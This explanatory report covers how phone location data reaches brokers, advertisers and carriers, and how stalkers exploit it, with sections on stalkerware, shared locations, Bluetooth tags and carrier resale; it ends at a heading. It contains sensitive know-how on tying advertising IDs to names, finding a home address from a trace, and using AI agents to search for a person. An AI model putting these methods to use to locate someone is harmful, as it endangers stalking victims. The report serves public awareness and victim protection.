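# Phone location data, stalking, and how machine learning helps to find people

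## How a phone's location reaches other people

Phone location data are records of where a mobile phone was at a given time. A phone produces them so that maps, weather forecasts and emergency calls can work, and app developers, mobile carriers, advertising companies and data brokers collect copies. Data brokers buy or collect personal data and sell it, usually without dealing with the people it describes. Much of the trade serves marketing, and government agencies are also large buyers, according to *Location Tracking*, an overview by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group. The same records can lead a stalker to someone who does not want to be found, and machine learning has begun to automate parts of that search.

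### Stalking and what a stalker looks for

Legal definitions of stalking vary by jurisdiction, but the US Office of Justice Programs' *Stalking* describes it in general as a pattern of behaviour, directed at a specific person, that would make a reasonable person afraid. One frightening visit is usually not stalking, but a second may make it so. All fifty states and the federal government treat stalking as a crime. *Stalking Victimization, 2016* (Truman and Morgan, 2021) counted respondents to a national survey as victims if the same unwanted behaviour had happened more than once, or if at least two different ones had happened once each. The conduct also had to cause fear for someone's safety or substantial emotional distress, or be of a kind that would frighten a reasonable person, such as an attack or damage to property. By that measure, 3.8 million US residents aged 16 or older, or 1.5%,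 were victims in 2016. A later Department of Justice survey put the figure for 2019 at 3.4 million.

Most victims know their stalker. In the 2016 survey, 69% did, 27% named a current or former partner, and about 17% named a stranger. Among those whose stalker used technology, 67% reported unwanted calls or messages, and 9% reported tracking through an electronic device or an app. The 9% is probably too low, because victims can report only tracking they noticed and the survey is ten years old.

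A stalker who turns to location data may have any of three tasks in mind:

- **Following a known person's phone.** This takes a continuing supply of fresh positions.
- **Finding where a named person lives**, for instance after a former partner has moved away. People change address rarely, so an old record will often do.
- **Naming an unknown person**, starting from a photograph or from a record of movements that carries no name.

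Stalkers tried to locate their victims long before smartphones existed. Of the victims whom Truman and Morgan classed under traditional stalking, 40% said the offender had pressed friends or family to find out where the victim was. Commercial data lets a stalker get this information from a seller who doesn't know the victim and has no reason to warn her.

### How a phone works out its position

Outdoors, a phone relies mainly on navigation satellites. Its receiver uses timed radio signals from several satellites to calculate its distance from each, then works out the one place that fits all the distances. Smartphones are typically accurate to within 4.9 metres under open sky, according to the US government's page *GPS Accuracy*. Buildings, bridges and trees reduce accuracy by blocking or reflecting the signals.

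Phones can use Wi-Fi to find their position indoors. Every Wi-Fi router broadcasts an identifying code, the BSSID, and routers rarely move once installed. Apple and Google each keep a database of the positions of hundreds of millions of routers. Phones running their software add to these databases by reporting the routers they pass. *Surveilling the Masses with Wi-Fi-Based Positioning Systems* (2024) describes how the two services respond when a phone requests its location. Google's takes a list of at least two nearby routers with their signal strengths and returns a position. Apple's returns the positions of the listed routers and up to 400 others nearby, and the phone calculates its own position from them. The result is usually accurate enough to identify a building or a small group of buildings.

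Bluetooth beacons can locate a phone even more precisely. Shops, stations and offices install these small transmitters in fixed spots, each with its own code, so a phone that detects one must be within a short distance of it. As Girish, Reardon and colleagues point out in *Your Signal, Their Data* (2025), a list of nearby routers or beacons is therefore a location record even if it contains no coordinates. For this reason, Google's phone operating system, Android, has since version 8 required apps to ask for location permission before they scan for Wi-Fi networks.

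The mobile carrier can also locate a phone, because its network has to track which cell tower the phone is using in order to deliver calls. The tower's position gives a rough location, accurate to a few hundred metres in a dense city and several kilometres in open country. Comparing signals at several towers makes it more precise. App settings don't affect this, because the carrier makes the measurement and the phone only has to be switched on and connected.

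The crudest clue to a phone's location is its IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Every server that an app contacts receives this address, which often points to a town or a part of one. Apps need no permission to use it, but with location permission they can get much more precise data. In August 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights organisation, reported that precise permission on Android gives positions within about 50 metres, and at best within about three, while approximate permission gives an area of roughly three square kilometres. On many streets a precise position is enough to pick out a house or a clinic, whereas an approximate one identifies only a neighbourhood.

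### One record and three routes to a buyer

Suppose that someone opens a weather app during a lunch break and has given it precise permission. The app now holds a record like this one, which is invented and much simplified:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Advertising ID | 5f0c2e9a-…-b71d |
| Time | 12 May 2026, 13:04:22 |
| Coordinates | 40.7812, −73.9665 (a lawn in Central Park, New York) |
| App | ExampleWeather |

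The advertising ID, which phones have had since 2012, is a resettable code that the operating system gives to apps so that advertisers can recognise the device. A location record sent with this ID contains no name, but other apps on the phone can obtain the same ID, so a company that receives records from a weather app and a game can combine them. Over weeks, the records form a location trace, a time-stamped series of one device's positions.

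Only the app's owner needs the phone's coordinates, or at least the town, to show a weather forecast. The record also reaches others through three commercial routes.

Developers seldom write a whole app themselves. They build in software development kits (SDKs), ready-made code from other companies that supplies maps, statistics or advertisements. EPIC explains that some SDKs come from brokers, who pay the developer according to the number of active users. The phone asks its user for permission only for the app, so once she agrees, every SDK inside it can read the same coordinates. The SDK then sends the record to its maker's server, so both the app's owner and the SDK's maker have it before it reaches the maker's customers. *X-Mode Social, Inc.; Public Comment* (2024), a case summary by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, lists the customers of one such broker: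 marketers, retailers, research organisations, private contractors working on national security, and other data brokers.

Refusing an app permission to use location may not stop it from sending data that reveals where the phone is. In August 2017 a security researcher found that AccuWeather's iPhone app was sending latitude, longitude, altitude and speed to Reveal Mobile, whose SDK it contained. When he refused the app location permission, it still sent Reveal the BSSID of his Wi-Fi router. AccuWeather replied that it collected no GPS coordinates from people who had opted out, but anyone with a router database can turn a BSSID into a position. This account comes from EPIC, which was a party to the dispute because it sued AccuWeather in 2018, but AccuWeather conceded that Wi-Fi information had been available to Reveal's SDK for a short time. AccuWeather removed the SDK and later separated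 permission for forecasts from permission for advertising.

Most advertising space in apps is sold through **real-time bidding**, an automatic auction that lasts a fraction of a second. When the weather app has an empty banner, its advertising code alerts an ad company, which puts the record into a message called a bid request and sends it to the computers of possible buyers. These computers compare the advertising ID with whatever they already hold about the device. Some reply with a price, and the highest bidder's advertisement appears.

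A bid request can carry much more than the four fields above. IAB Technology Lab's *OpenRTB API Specification Version 2.5* (2016), an older version of the industry's standard format, includes fields for the IP address, the phone's model and carrier, the accuracy of the position in metres and the number of seconds since the phone measured it. It also has fields for the user's year of birth, gender and home location. The standard recommends some of these fields and leaves others optional, so requests differ. FTC staff noted that buyers have historically pressed apps and websites to share as much data as possible, especially location, in return for higher prices.

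Only one bidder places the advertisement, but all of them receive the record. FTC staff wrote that a single auction could potentially have dozens of bidders, and EFF wrote of thousands of companies over a day. Few technical controls stop a losing bidder from keeping what it has seen. According to the FTC's *Mobilewalla Complaint*, the broker Mobilewalla bid on behalf of clients and stored the contents of the requests whether it won or lost, although the auction companies' terms forbade this. By its own estimate, about 60% of its consumer data between January 2018 and June 2020 came from auctions, and in 2019 it gathered over 273 million advertising IDs with locations attached. (The number of people is smaller, because a reset gives the same phone a new ID.) A final FTC order now bars Mobilewalla from collecting auction data for any purpose except bidding, but the company settled, so no court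 tested the allegations. Separately, a buyer of location data, US Customs and Border Protection, acknowledged in a document about its purchases that some of the data came from real-time bidding. EFF reported this in March 2026 from material that the news site 404 Media had obtained.

On this route, the developer may not know where the record goes. After hackers broke into the broker Gravy Analytics in 2025, journalists found thousands of apps named in its files, and several developers said they had never heard of the company. In a later audit of advertising SDKs, EFF found four that share location by default, according to their documentation for developers.

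**Direct sale.** The app's owner can also sell location records directly, sending them from its own server to the buyer's. The transfer leaves no trace on the phone, so a researcher watching the phone's network traffic, as one did with AccuWeather, would see only an app fetching its forecast. The Los Angeles City Attorney sued the owner of the Weather Channel app in January 2019, alleging that it sold location data to third parties without telling users clearly enough. The parties settled in 2020, on terms that the law firm Proskauer called narrow in *Eclipsed by evolving law policy and technology seminal mobile location data case* (2020). The app's owner and the broker can also be the same company. X-Mode published two apps of its own, Drunk Mode and Walk Against Humanity, and the FTC alleged that it had not fully told their users what it would do with their locations.

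After the first sale, the routes merge as brokers buy from one another, and the same record may pass through several of them before anyone uses it. According to the FTC's complaint against Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel, the companies collected no data directly from phones. They bought it from suppliers who might themselves have bought it from others, and claimed to process over 17 billion signals a day from about a billion devices. Resch notes in *Surveillance for Sale* that when governments buy data from such companies, the people in the data receive no notice. A user who wants to know who holds her lunch-hour record would have to ask companies whose names she has no way of learning.

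### From an advertising ID to a name

Brokers often describe records like the one above as anonymous because the records identify a phone by a code. The FTC rejected that description in Mobilewalla's case. A company can link the code to a person in several ways.

The simplest way to link an advertising ID to a person is a lookup table. A shopping app has its customer's email address, because she typed it in, and it can read her phone's advertising ID. If it sells the pair, any buyer can attach her email address to every record with that ID. Sellers often hash the address first, using a formula to turn it into a fixed string of letters and numbers. Hashing hides the address from a casual reader but does little to prevent matching, because the same formula always turns the same address into the same string. Two companies that each hold the hash can therefore use it to join their files. According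 to the FTC, Mobilewalla bought hashed email addresses and phone numbers tied to advertising IDs, as well as unhashed phone numbers. Other brokers advertise a service that matches the IDs to names and street addresses.

Resetting the advertising ID often fails to break these links, because a phone also has identifiers that its user cannot easily change. If an SDK has stored the old advertising ID with a permanent identifier, it can use that identifier to connect the new advertising ID to the old history. Girish and colleagues examined 52 SDKs that scan for Wi-Fi or Bluetooth signals, found in at least 9,976 Android apps, and saw evidence of such linking in 19% of the SDKs. Google forbids this linking for advertising and analytics unless the company doing it is sufficiently open about it.

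Without such a table, the positions themselves can help identify a phone's owner. Most traces return repeatedly to a few places, mainly home and work, and a home address usually narrows the possible owners to a few residents. The FTC alleged that Mobilewalla had often identified home addresses from where a device spent the evening. In a 2020 email, its chief executive said the company could do this accurately because it stored long location histories.

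A person's laptop, tablet and second phone have different identifiers, and companies want to know that they belong to the same person. If she logs in to the same account on each, the match is certain. Without a login, companies rely on probabilistic matching, which uses the internet connections, places and hours that two devices have in common to estimate how likely they are to share an owner.

An invented example shows the reasoning. A town has 10,000 phones, and one of them belongs to the owner of a certain laptop. The laptop spends every night on one home internet connection, along with the owner's phone and the phones of two housemates. The shared IP address cuts 10,000 candidates to three, each with a probability of one in three. Now suppose that the laptop spends its weekdays on an office connection, that one of the three phones does so too, and that a housemate would have only a 1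 in 50 chance of working at that office. The probability that this phone is the owner's rises to

1 ÷ (1 + 2 × 1/50) ≈ 96%.

Two coincidences are nearly enough to establish a match. But the figure depends on the 1 in 50, which is a guess about how people live. That guess is badly wrong for a couple who share both a home and a workplace, and the method may then assign one partner's movements to the other. Such a mistake matters little to an advertiser, but someone relying on the match to find a person may go to the wrong address.

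### Location brokers and people-search sites

The term "data broker" covers two kinds of business that a stalker would use differently. A location broker such as X-Mode or Mobilewalla sells positions in bulk, listed by advertising ID. It also sells audience segments, lists of devices or people that share an observed or predicted trait, for example "Young Mothers". Its customers are mostly companies and public agencies with a contract. A people-search site lets anyone look up one person by name and buy their address, phone number and relatives' names. It gets this information from public records and purchased files.

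Someone who knows a person's name and wants their address can most easily use a people-search site, but the site cannot show where that person is this afternoon. A location broker's data may come much closer to showing that, but it cannot be searched by name, and brokers do not normally sell to private individuals. This limit on who can buy the data is a commercial practice, and brokers can make exceptions. According to the FTC, one Mobilewalla client proposed drawing a boundary around the homes of people connected with a private lawsuit and tracking where they had gone over the previous two years.

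The two kinds of broker reveal more together than either does alone. A location trace that ends each night at the same house gives an address, and a people-search site that allows searches by address can identify the residents.

### Where machine learning enters

Much of this needs no machine learning (software that derives its rules from examples). An ordinary database query can list every device that came within 100 metres of a building on a given afternoon, and a simple lookup can join two files on a hashed email address. Machine learning becomes useful when the answer is uncertain or the data is not in a table.

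Sorting places and people into categories is the oldest of these uses. A model can guess from the hours and length of visits whether a place is a home, a workplace or a shop, and from a set of visits whether the phone's owner is likely to be a parent, a churchgoer or a patient. Another use is linking devices that belong to the same person. A company can train a model on pairs of devices that it knows from logins have the same owner. The model then learns how much each coincidence should count, so the company doesn't have to guess a figure such as 1 in 50.

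Such systems could once make little use of photographs unless the files contained coordinates. Now a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, can use buildings, plants and signs to estimate where someone took a picture, and face-recognition software can compare a face with others online. The newest development is the AI agent, a language model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as web search. An agent can search for a person from start to finish, using the results of each query to choose the next and comparing what it finds. Most of what it reads was already available to a patient human searcher, but finding it took hours of work.

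## Tracking by partners with monitoring apps, shared locations and Bluetooth tags

A partner or former partner seldom needs to buy data from a broker, because he may already know the code to the victim's phone, share an account with her or have a key to her car. Three kinds of consumer product can then show him where she is: secret monitoring apps, location sharing between friends or family, and small Bluetooth tags for finding lost keys.

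### What victim surveys can measure

The most detailed official figures come from the US Department of Justice's 2019 survey, which about 105,000 people completed. Four in five stalking victims said the stalker had used technology, which includes sending unwanted messages. Of those victims, 22% said the stalker had spied on them with cameras, listening devices or monitoring software, and 14%, an estimated 394,000 people, said the stalker had tracked their location with an electronic device or an app.

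A quarter of all victims named a current or former partner as the stalker. The share was 11% among victims of only traditional stalking, such as following, 18% among victims of only technology-based stalking, and 35% among victims of both. A stalker who uses both methods can use the victim's live location to decide where to show up.

These figures predate Apple's AirTag, which went on sale in 2021. They come from the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Supplemental Victimization Survey (SVS)*, which lists no results later than 2019. Newer figures come from the *National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey* (2025) by the CDC, the US public-health agency, and from Britain's Office for National Statistics and the Australian Bureau of Statistics.

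| Survey | Respondents | Experienced stalking | Location tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Justice, 2019 | about 105,000 people aged 16 or older | 1.3% in the past year | 14% of victims whose stalker used technology |
| CDC, 2023–24 | 15,609 adults | 22.5% of women and 9.7% of men, over a lifetime | about 17% of female victims, by GPS (CDC, 2016–17) |
| Office for National Statistics, year to March 2026 | people aged 16 or older in England and Wales | 3.9% in the past year | no separate figure in the main results |
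| Australian Bureau of Statistics, 2021–22 | 11,900 adults | 3.4% of women in the past year | 53% of women whose stalker was a male partner, including following in person |

The rows can't be used to rank the countries, because the surveys define stalking differently and cover different periods. The Australian survey, for instance, counted behaviour as stalking if the target believed it was intended to cause fear or distress and it happened more than once or took more than one form. The 53% figure, from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's *Stalking and surveillance*, combines men who followed a woman in person with men who tracked her location electronically.

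The same overview reports a 2022 survey by Australia's online-safety regulator in which 18% of 4,800 adults said someone had tracked their location electronically without consent. That is far higher than any single-year stalking rate, partly because a single episode would count even if it frightened nobody. In another Australian survey, 19% of respondents admitted to monitoring or controlling someone through technology, including 22% of women and 16% of men. Women are more likely than men to be victims of stalking, which involves fear. Since the age of 15, 20% of Australian women and 6.8% of men have experienced it.

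In England and Wales, stalking by partners and relatives rose significantly in the year to March 2026, and the share of people who suffered any abuse by a former partner rose from 5.0% to 6.9%. The Office for National Statistics believes part of the increase in domestic abuse is real, but it had also changed the questionnaire, which probably affected the size of the increase.

None of these surveys can show how often stalkers use data from brokers. The US questionnaire covers twelve kinds of behaviour, but not buying location records or an address. Most victims could not answer such a question anyway. A woman who sees her former husband outside her new flat knows that he has found it, but not whether he asked her sister, hid a tag in her car or paid a people-search site. The share of stalking that involves broker data could therefore be tiny or substantial.

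### Stalkerware and apps with two uses

Stalkerware is software that someone installs on another person's phone to monitor them secretly. The installer usually needs to have the phone in hand and unlocked. The app then copies positions, messages, photographs and call records to the seller's server, and the customer reads them on a website. Some services don't need an app on the phone. Instead, the customer supplies the victim's Apple account name and password, and the service fetches whatever the victim's iPhone has saved to iCloud, Apple's online storage. Getting a new phone would not help the victim, because it would save to the same account.

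Many of the apps that abusers use also have a legitimate purpose. *The Spyware Used in Intimate Partner Violence* (Chatterjee, Doerfler and colleagues, 2018) was the first large study of the market. The researchers ran the kinds of searches that a jealous partner might run, then trained a machine-learning classifier to discard irrelevant results. They found several hundred apps that could be used to monitor a partner. Dozens were open spyware, but most were "dual-use" apps, with purposes such as child safety or recovering a stolen phone. Some developers of these apps courted abusers through advertisements, blog posts and customer support. None of the antivirus and anti-spyware programs that the researchers tried treated the dual-use apps as a threat.

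Parental-control apps can still be hard to tell apart from stalkerware. In *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (2025), Maier, Tanczer and Klausner compared 20 parental-control apps from Google's official store with 20 that users have to download elsewhere. Of the 20 from outside the store, eight matched known technical signs of stalkerware, half had no privacy policy, and three sent sensitive data without encryption. A parent who wants to supervise a child openly has little need for an app that hides itself, so whether an app hides itself is a better way to judge it than whether its name includes the word "parental".

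*Towards Stalkerware Detection with Precise Warnings* (Han, Roundy and Tamersoy, 2021) describes Dosmelt, a machine learning system that detects stalkerware from the titles and descriptions of apps in Android stores. Antivirus firms mostly examine an app's code, but sellers of stalkerware also have to tell customers what it does. Given one stalkerware app and one other app at random, Dosmelt's best version ranked the stalkerware higher about 96% of the time. The system also identified which kinds of data an app took, so that users could be warned whether someone was reading their messages or following their movements. It found hundreds of apps that were missing from an existing threat list.

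*The Many Kinds of Creepware Used for Interpersonal Attacks* (Roundy et al., 2020) describes an earlier system, CreepRank, that didn't use app descriptions. It scored apps by how often they appeared on the same phones as known monitoring apps, using records from 50 million Android devices. Google removed 813 apps after the researchers reported their findings.

Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when stalkerware is rare. In a hypothetical store with a million apps, of which 1,000 are stalkerware, a detector that catches 90% of the stalkerware and wrongly flags 1% of the other apps would flag 900 stalkerware apps and 9,990 harmless ones. Only about one flagged app in twelve would be stalkerware, so someone would have to check the list. Detectors that examine only an app's code and description also miss whether the person being tracked agreed to it. The same child-safety app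 may be acceptable on a nine-year-old's phone but stalkerware on a wife's.

### Sellers who lose what they collect

Companies that sell stalkerware store everything their customers gather, so a victim's messages and movements end up with a business she has probably never heard of. In *No Privacy Among Spies* (2023), Liu, Rao and colleagues analyzed 14 leading Android spyware apps and found that some sent private data unencrypted or stored it online with little or no protection. In *Vulnerability in Stalkerware Apps*, Schneier (2022) drew attention to a flaw that the news site TechCrunch had found in a whole family of apps. The flaw was in the website where the stalker views the data, so a victim could not have fixed it by securing her phone.

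In February 2025 TechCrunch reported a flaw in three more apps, Cocospy, Spyic and Spyzie, that let outsiders see the messages, photographs and locations taken from victims' phones. The flaw also exposed about 3.2 million customer email addresses, according to Malwarebytes' *Stalkerware apps go dark after data breach* (2025). Almost 876,000 of them came from Spyic, according to *Spyic Data Breach*, an entry on Have I Been Pwned, a website where people can check whether their address has leaked. By May the company behind the apps had taken them offline without explanation.

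The leak at another seller, SpyX, exposed victims more directly. Have I Been Pwned's *SpyX Data Breach* describes a set of iCloud logins containing targets' email addresses and plain-text Apple passwords, which the service probably used for monitoring. Anyone with the file could have tried to log in to those accounts. TechNadu's *Stalkerware Data Breach* cites reports from March 2025 that the SpyX data included nearly two million people.

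TechNadu's article is mainly about a February 2026 leak, in which an activist hacker published about 536,000 lines of payment records from customers of several monitoring services, including uMobix, Geofinder and Xnspy. These records identify buyers and contain no data from victims' phones. An earlier Xnspy breach, in 2022, exposed data from more than 60,000 monitored devices, according to Mysterium VPN, a seller of privacy software.

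TechCrunch keeps a tally of stalkerware companies known to have been hacked or to have leaked data since 2017. The forum post *Hacked, leaked, exposed* put the tally at 26 or more after a leak at Catwatchful. ScamWatchHQ later put it at 27 companies, four of which had been breached more than once.

Regulators and prosecutors have acted against very few of these companies. In 2021 the FTC banned the maker of the SpyFone app and its chief executive from the surveillance business. The FTC objected to the secret monitoring and to poor security, which had let a hacker take customers' and victims' data in 2018. It ordered the company to delete the data it had collected and to notify the owners of the monitored phones. In December 2025 the FTC refused the chief executive's request to lift the ban.

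Criminal cases are rarer still. Bryan Fleming founded pcTattletale, a Michigan company that marketed its app as a way to spy on spouses and others without their consent. In 2021 a security researcher testing a trial version found that the company had not secured the screenshots it secretly took of victims' phones, according to Malwarebytes' *pcTattletale founder pleads guilty as US cracks down on stalkerware* (2026). The company closed after a later data breach. In January 2026 Fleming pleaded guilty to one count of making, selling and advertising an interception device. A federal judge in San Diego then fined him $5,000 and sentenced him to the one day he had already served, according to The Record's *First stalkerware maker prosecuted since 2014 receives no jail time*. The sentence also includes supervised release, according to CyberScoop's *pcTattleTale stalkerware maker sentence includes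 fine, supervised release*.

This was the first US conviction of a stalkerware maker in more than a decade, so it matters as a precedent, but it looks weak as a deterrent. pcTattletale, Cocospy and their sister apps all disappeared after breaches, which also hurt victims, rather than because a court closed them.

In England and Wales, stalking is harder to prove if the victim shows no fear or does not know about it, as is true of most people with working stalkerware on their phones. On 26 November 2026 the government announced a new stalking offence that would be based on the stalker's behaviour and its likely effect on a reasonable person, according to the Home Office's *Biggest shake-up of stalking laws in over a decade* (2026). It will replace two existing offences, but Parliament has yet to receive the bill. Since the day of the announcement, courts have been able to directly impose an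 order that restricts a stalker's behaviour, even without a conviction.

### Location sharing and consent under pressure

Apple, Google and many smaller companies let people share their live location with friends or relatives. The phone sends its location to the company's server at intervals, and everyone in the group sees it on a map. The sharing is open, and the person who shares has agreed to it, at least on the screen, and can stop at any time.

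In an abusive relationship, a woman may not be free to refuse location sharing or turn it off. Her partner can present sharing as proof of trust or demand it after an argument, and he can notice within minutes if she stops. The software records the same consent from a couple who find the map useful as from a woman who fears what will happen if she turns sharing off. Sharing can also continue after the relationship ends, because people forget which permissions they granted years ago.

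Separation does not always end an abuser's access to a partner's devices and accounts. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare cites research on parents who share custody, which found that abusers used child handovers to install or check tracking devices, or got the child to reveal the other parent's password. If a child's phone or tablet is in the father's family group, it can show him the mother's new address when the child takes it there each week.

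Family apps can also supply the commercial trade in location data. Keegan and Ng of the news site The Markup reported in December 2021 that Life360, a family-safety app with tens of millions of users, sold precise location data to about a dozen brokers. A former engineer at X-Mode, one of the brokers, told them that Life360's data was among the most valuable the company had. Life360 announced the following month that it would end most of these sales.

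### Bluetooth tags and the phones around them

An AirTag has no satellite receiver or internet connection, but it broadcasts a short Bluetooth message every few seconds. When a stranger's iPhone picks up the message, it sends Apple its own position without the stranger noticing. The position is encrypted so that only the tag's owner can read it, and the owner then sees the tag on a map. Google runs a similar network of Android phones, and Samsung and Tile have their own.

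A partner can also track someone by hiding a Bluetooth tag in a coat lining or under a car seat. The Congressional Research Service's *Stalking Concerns Raised by Bluetooth Tracking Technologies* pointed out in 2022 that people can attach tags to someone's car or belongings to follow them in real time. Tags suit this purpose because they are cheap, their batteries last for months, and the abuser never has to touch the victim's phone. Nearby phones report the tag's location, so in a city it is usually recent.

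Apple and Google try to limit the misuse by having the victim's phone look for tags that travel with her. The phone works roughly as follows:

1. It listens for Bluetooth messages in the format that tags use.
2. It ignores any tag whose message indicates that the owner is close by, since that tag is probably on its owner's own keys.
3. For each remaining tag it stores the identifier in the message, the time and its own position.
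4. It checks whether the same identifier keeps turning up in places far enough apart and over a long enough time.
5. If so, it warns its user, shows where it met the tag and offers to make the tag play a sound.

The fourth step requires a compromise between false alarms and late warnings. A tag on another passenger's lost umbrella may stay near the phone for an hour on a train, and if the phone warns about harmless tags like this too often, people learn to ignore the warnings. But if the phone waits for stronger evidence, the tag's owner may find out where the victim lives before the warning arrives.

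Rotating identifiers make the fourth step harder. Tags change their codes because otherwise a shopping centre with a few Bluetooth receivers could follow a tag's owner from shop to shop. If a hidden tag changed its code every 15 minutes, the victim's phone would detect four codes during an hour's drive, each for 15 minutes, which would look much like four tags in four nearby cars. If the code lasted all day, the phone would detect it at home, at work and at the gym, and the pattern would be easy to recognise.

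An AirTag changes its code about every 15 minutes when it is near its owner, but only once a day when it has lost contact with its owner. This gives the victim's phone up to a day to detect that the same code is travelling with it. This works least well for someone who lives with her stalker. The tag in her bag comes within range of his phone every evening and goes back to changing its code every 15 minutes, and it may never be apart from him long enough to count as suspicious.

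At first these warnings stopped at the border between phone systems, so an Android phone did not automatically warn its user about an AirTag. Apple and Google published a joint draft standard in May 2023 and submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft sets requirements for any maker of tags:

- The tag must broadcast in a common format, indicate whether its owner is near, and keep one code for 24 hours when the owner is away.
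- After 8 to 24 hours apart from its owner, it must make a noise when something moves it.
- Someone who finds it must be able to make it play a sound, read its identifier and learn how to disable it.
- The company behind the network must keep a record that links each tag to its owner's account, for police with a valid legal request.

In May 2024 both companies began sending the joint alerts, on iPhones with iOS 17.5 and on phones with Android 6 or later. Several tag makers promised that their future products would comply. The standard binds only companies that adopt it, and a tracker with its own satellite receiver and mobile connection does not depend on passing phones, so someone may still be tracking a victim who has received no alert.

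In early tests, the warnings were late and faint. Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post let a colleague track him with an AirTag for a week in 2021. His iPhone alerted him, but the tag made no sound for three days and then chirped lightly for about 15 seconds. An Android user would have had no other warning. A month later, Apple cut the delay to between 8 and 24 hours, and the draft standard uses the same range. Eight hours may still be more than enough time for a stalker to learn someone's new address.

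A larger body of evidence comes from AirGuard, a free Android app that researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt built when Android had no automatic alerts for AirTags. In *Please Unstalk Me* (2024), Heinrich, Würsching and Hollick reported that the app had more than 200,000 active installations and was sending about 1,400 warnings of possible tracking a day. A warning did not always mean stalking, since a tag on borrowed keys can trigger one. They also surveyed 5,253 people online. Of those who had experienced stalking, 44% said it had involved location tracking, and trackers were most often hidden in cars. The 44% figure is about three times the 14% in the US survey, but people who answer an online questionnaire about trackers are more likely than others to have encountered one.

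Victims have also sued Apple. In *Hughes v. Apple*, which began in a California federal court in December 2022, about three dozen people allege that Apple sold AirTags with inadequate safeguards, knowing that stalkers would use them. Apple argued that it was not responsible for what criminals did with the product. In March 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed most of the claims but let three plaintiffs proceed with claims of negligence and defective design. At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' account is true. He left open whether California law required Apple to do more, so the ruling established that stalking victims can bring such a claim but did not find Apple liable.

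### When removing a tracker raises the danger

A victim who discovers a tracker will usually want to get rid of it at once, but doing so can be dangerous. Once she deletes the app, leaves the sharing group or takes the battery out of the tag, the abuser stops receiving her location and can guess why. If he was tracking her to control her, he may confront her or look for another way to track her. A study cited by the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare found that 42% of women killed by a male partner had been stalked by him beforehand. This is why support workers treat a partner who stalks as a serious risk, although the figure does not show that removing trackers leads to killings.

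Victims are generally advised to plan before removing a tracking app or tag, and to do so on a device that the abuser has never handled. Stalkerware such as pcTattletale takes screenshots, so the abuser may see a search for a women's shelter made on the monitored phone. A security scan on that phone may alert him in the same way. The tracker is also evidence. The police can ask Apple or Google whose account a tag belongs to, but they need its identifier, which a victim may no longer have if she has thrown the tag away.

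Since December 2024, an Android user who receives a tag alert has been able to stop her phone from reporting its location to Google's tag network for up to 24 hours, which gives her time to decide what to do. Other people's phones still report the tag, so the pause protects her best when few other phones are nearby.

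## Mobile carriers that resold their customers' locations

Until 2019 the largest US mobile carriers sold other companies access to the locations of their customers' phones. Those companies resold the access, and anyone at the end of the supply chain could look up a phone by its number. This suited a stalker better than most brokers' data, which lists positions by advertising ID, because a former partner usually knows the victim's number and doesn't have to work out which record is hers. The lookups also needed no machine learning, because the carrier's network had already calculated the phone's position.

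### How the resale worked

The carriers sold wholesalers, called aggregators, access to the phone locations that their networks recorded. The aggregators resold this access to companies that offered location-based services, as the Supreme Court explained in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026). For example, a roadside-assistance firm could find a stranded driver, and a bank could check whether a customer's phone was near their card when someone used it.

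The most detailed account of the trade is *In the Matter of T-Mobile USA, Inc.* (2024), an order by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies. T-Mobile dealt directly with two aggregators, LocationSmart and Zumigo. Including those two, 75 companies had access to its customers' locations. Some of these companies resold access, so T-Mobile often had no contract with the company that looked up a phone's location.

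Turning off an app's location permission didn't prevent this tracking, because the carrier's network supplied the position. The network could also locate phones that weren't smartphones. Customers could avoid being located only by disconnecting their phones from the mobile network, which would also have stopped their calls. According to the abstract of a talk by Cox, a reporter who investigated the trade, the data for sale included highly precise GPS positions as well as cell-tower information.

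### Where the consent check failed

Since 2007, FCC rules have generally required carriers to get a customer's express consent before disclosing her location. The carriers tried to pass this duty by contract to the companies that received the data. In T-Mobile's programme, the company providing the final service had to notify the phone's owner and get her agreement. She could agree by replying to a text message or on a website, and T-Mobile also accepted implied consent from someone who asked for a service that plainly needed her location, such as a tow truck. The aggregator was supposed to monitor the service provider, and T-Mobile was supposed to monitor the aggregator.

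T-Mobile also reviewed what each company planned to do with the data. If it approved the plan, it issued an identification code that the company had to attach to every request. The code identified the approved service a request was supposed to be for, but not whether the phone's owner had agreed. A company with permission for one service could attach the same code to requests for another, and T-Mobile could not tell the difference. The FCC called the code "a technology-based variant of the honor system".

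T-Mobile had an early warning of this weakness in July 2017, when an outsider told it that a company was secretly tracking phones for bail bond firms, which put up bail for defendants and want to find those who fail to appear in court. The company was LocateUrCell, which T-Mobile had approved to help people find their own lost phones. LocationSmart cut off LocateUrCell's access that September. T-Mobile asked LocationSmart for assurances about its monitoring and kept the programme going.

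The two best-known cases followed the same pattern:

| Stage | The Securus service | The Motherboard test |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | T-Mobile, among others | T-Mobile |
| Aggregator | LocationSmart | Zumigo |
| Further reseller | 3Cinteractive | none |
| Company offering lookups | Securus | MicroBilt |
| Its customer | a Missouri sheriff | a bail bond company |
| Others who received the location | none needed | a bail-industry source, then the reporter |
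| Evidence of permission | any uploaded document | the customer's stated reason |

### The sheriff's uploads

Securus provides phone services to jails and prisons. T-Mobile had approved Securus's use of location data for a service that handled inmates' collect calls. Securus used the same code for another service, which let police and prison officials locate phones. T-Mobile had never reviewed that service.

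To locate a phone through Securus, an official entered its number, uploaded a document and ticked a box certifying that the document authorized the search. Securus returned the location immediately, whatever the document contained. Cory Hutcheson, the sheriff of Mississippi County, Missouri, uploaded his health insurance policy, his car insurance policy and pages from sheriffs' training materials. Prosecutors said he made thousands of requests and located hundreds of people without valid legal authority. According to the charges, some of them were other law-enforcement officers.

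The New York Times revealed the service on 10 May 2018, and T-Mobile cut off Securus the next day. Hutcheson pleaded guilty to federal charges that November and was later sentenced to six months in prison. His case is the best-documented misuse of the carriers' data. Securus had accepted Hutcheson, a public official, as an authorised user, so stopping him would have required someone to read the documents as well as check who was asking.

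A separate flaw in LocationSmart's website let anyone locate nearly any phone in the United States without needing false documents.

### The $300 lookup

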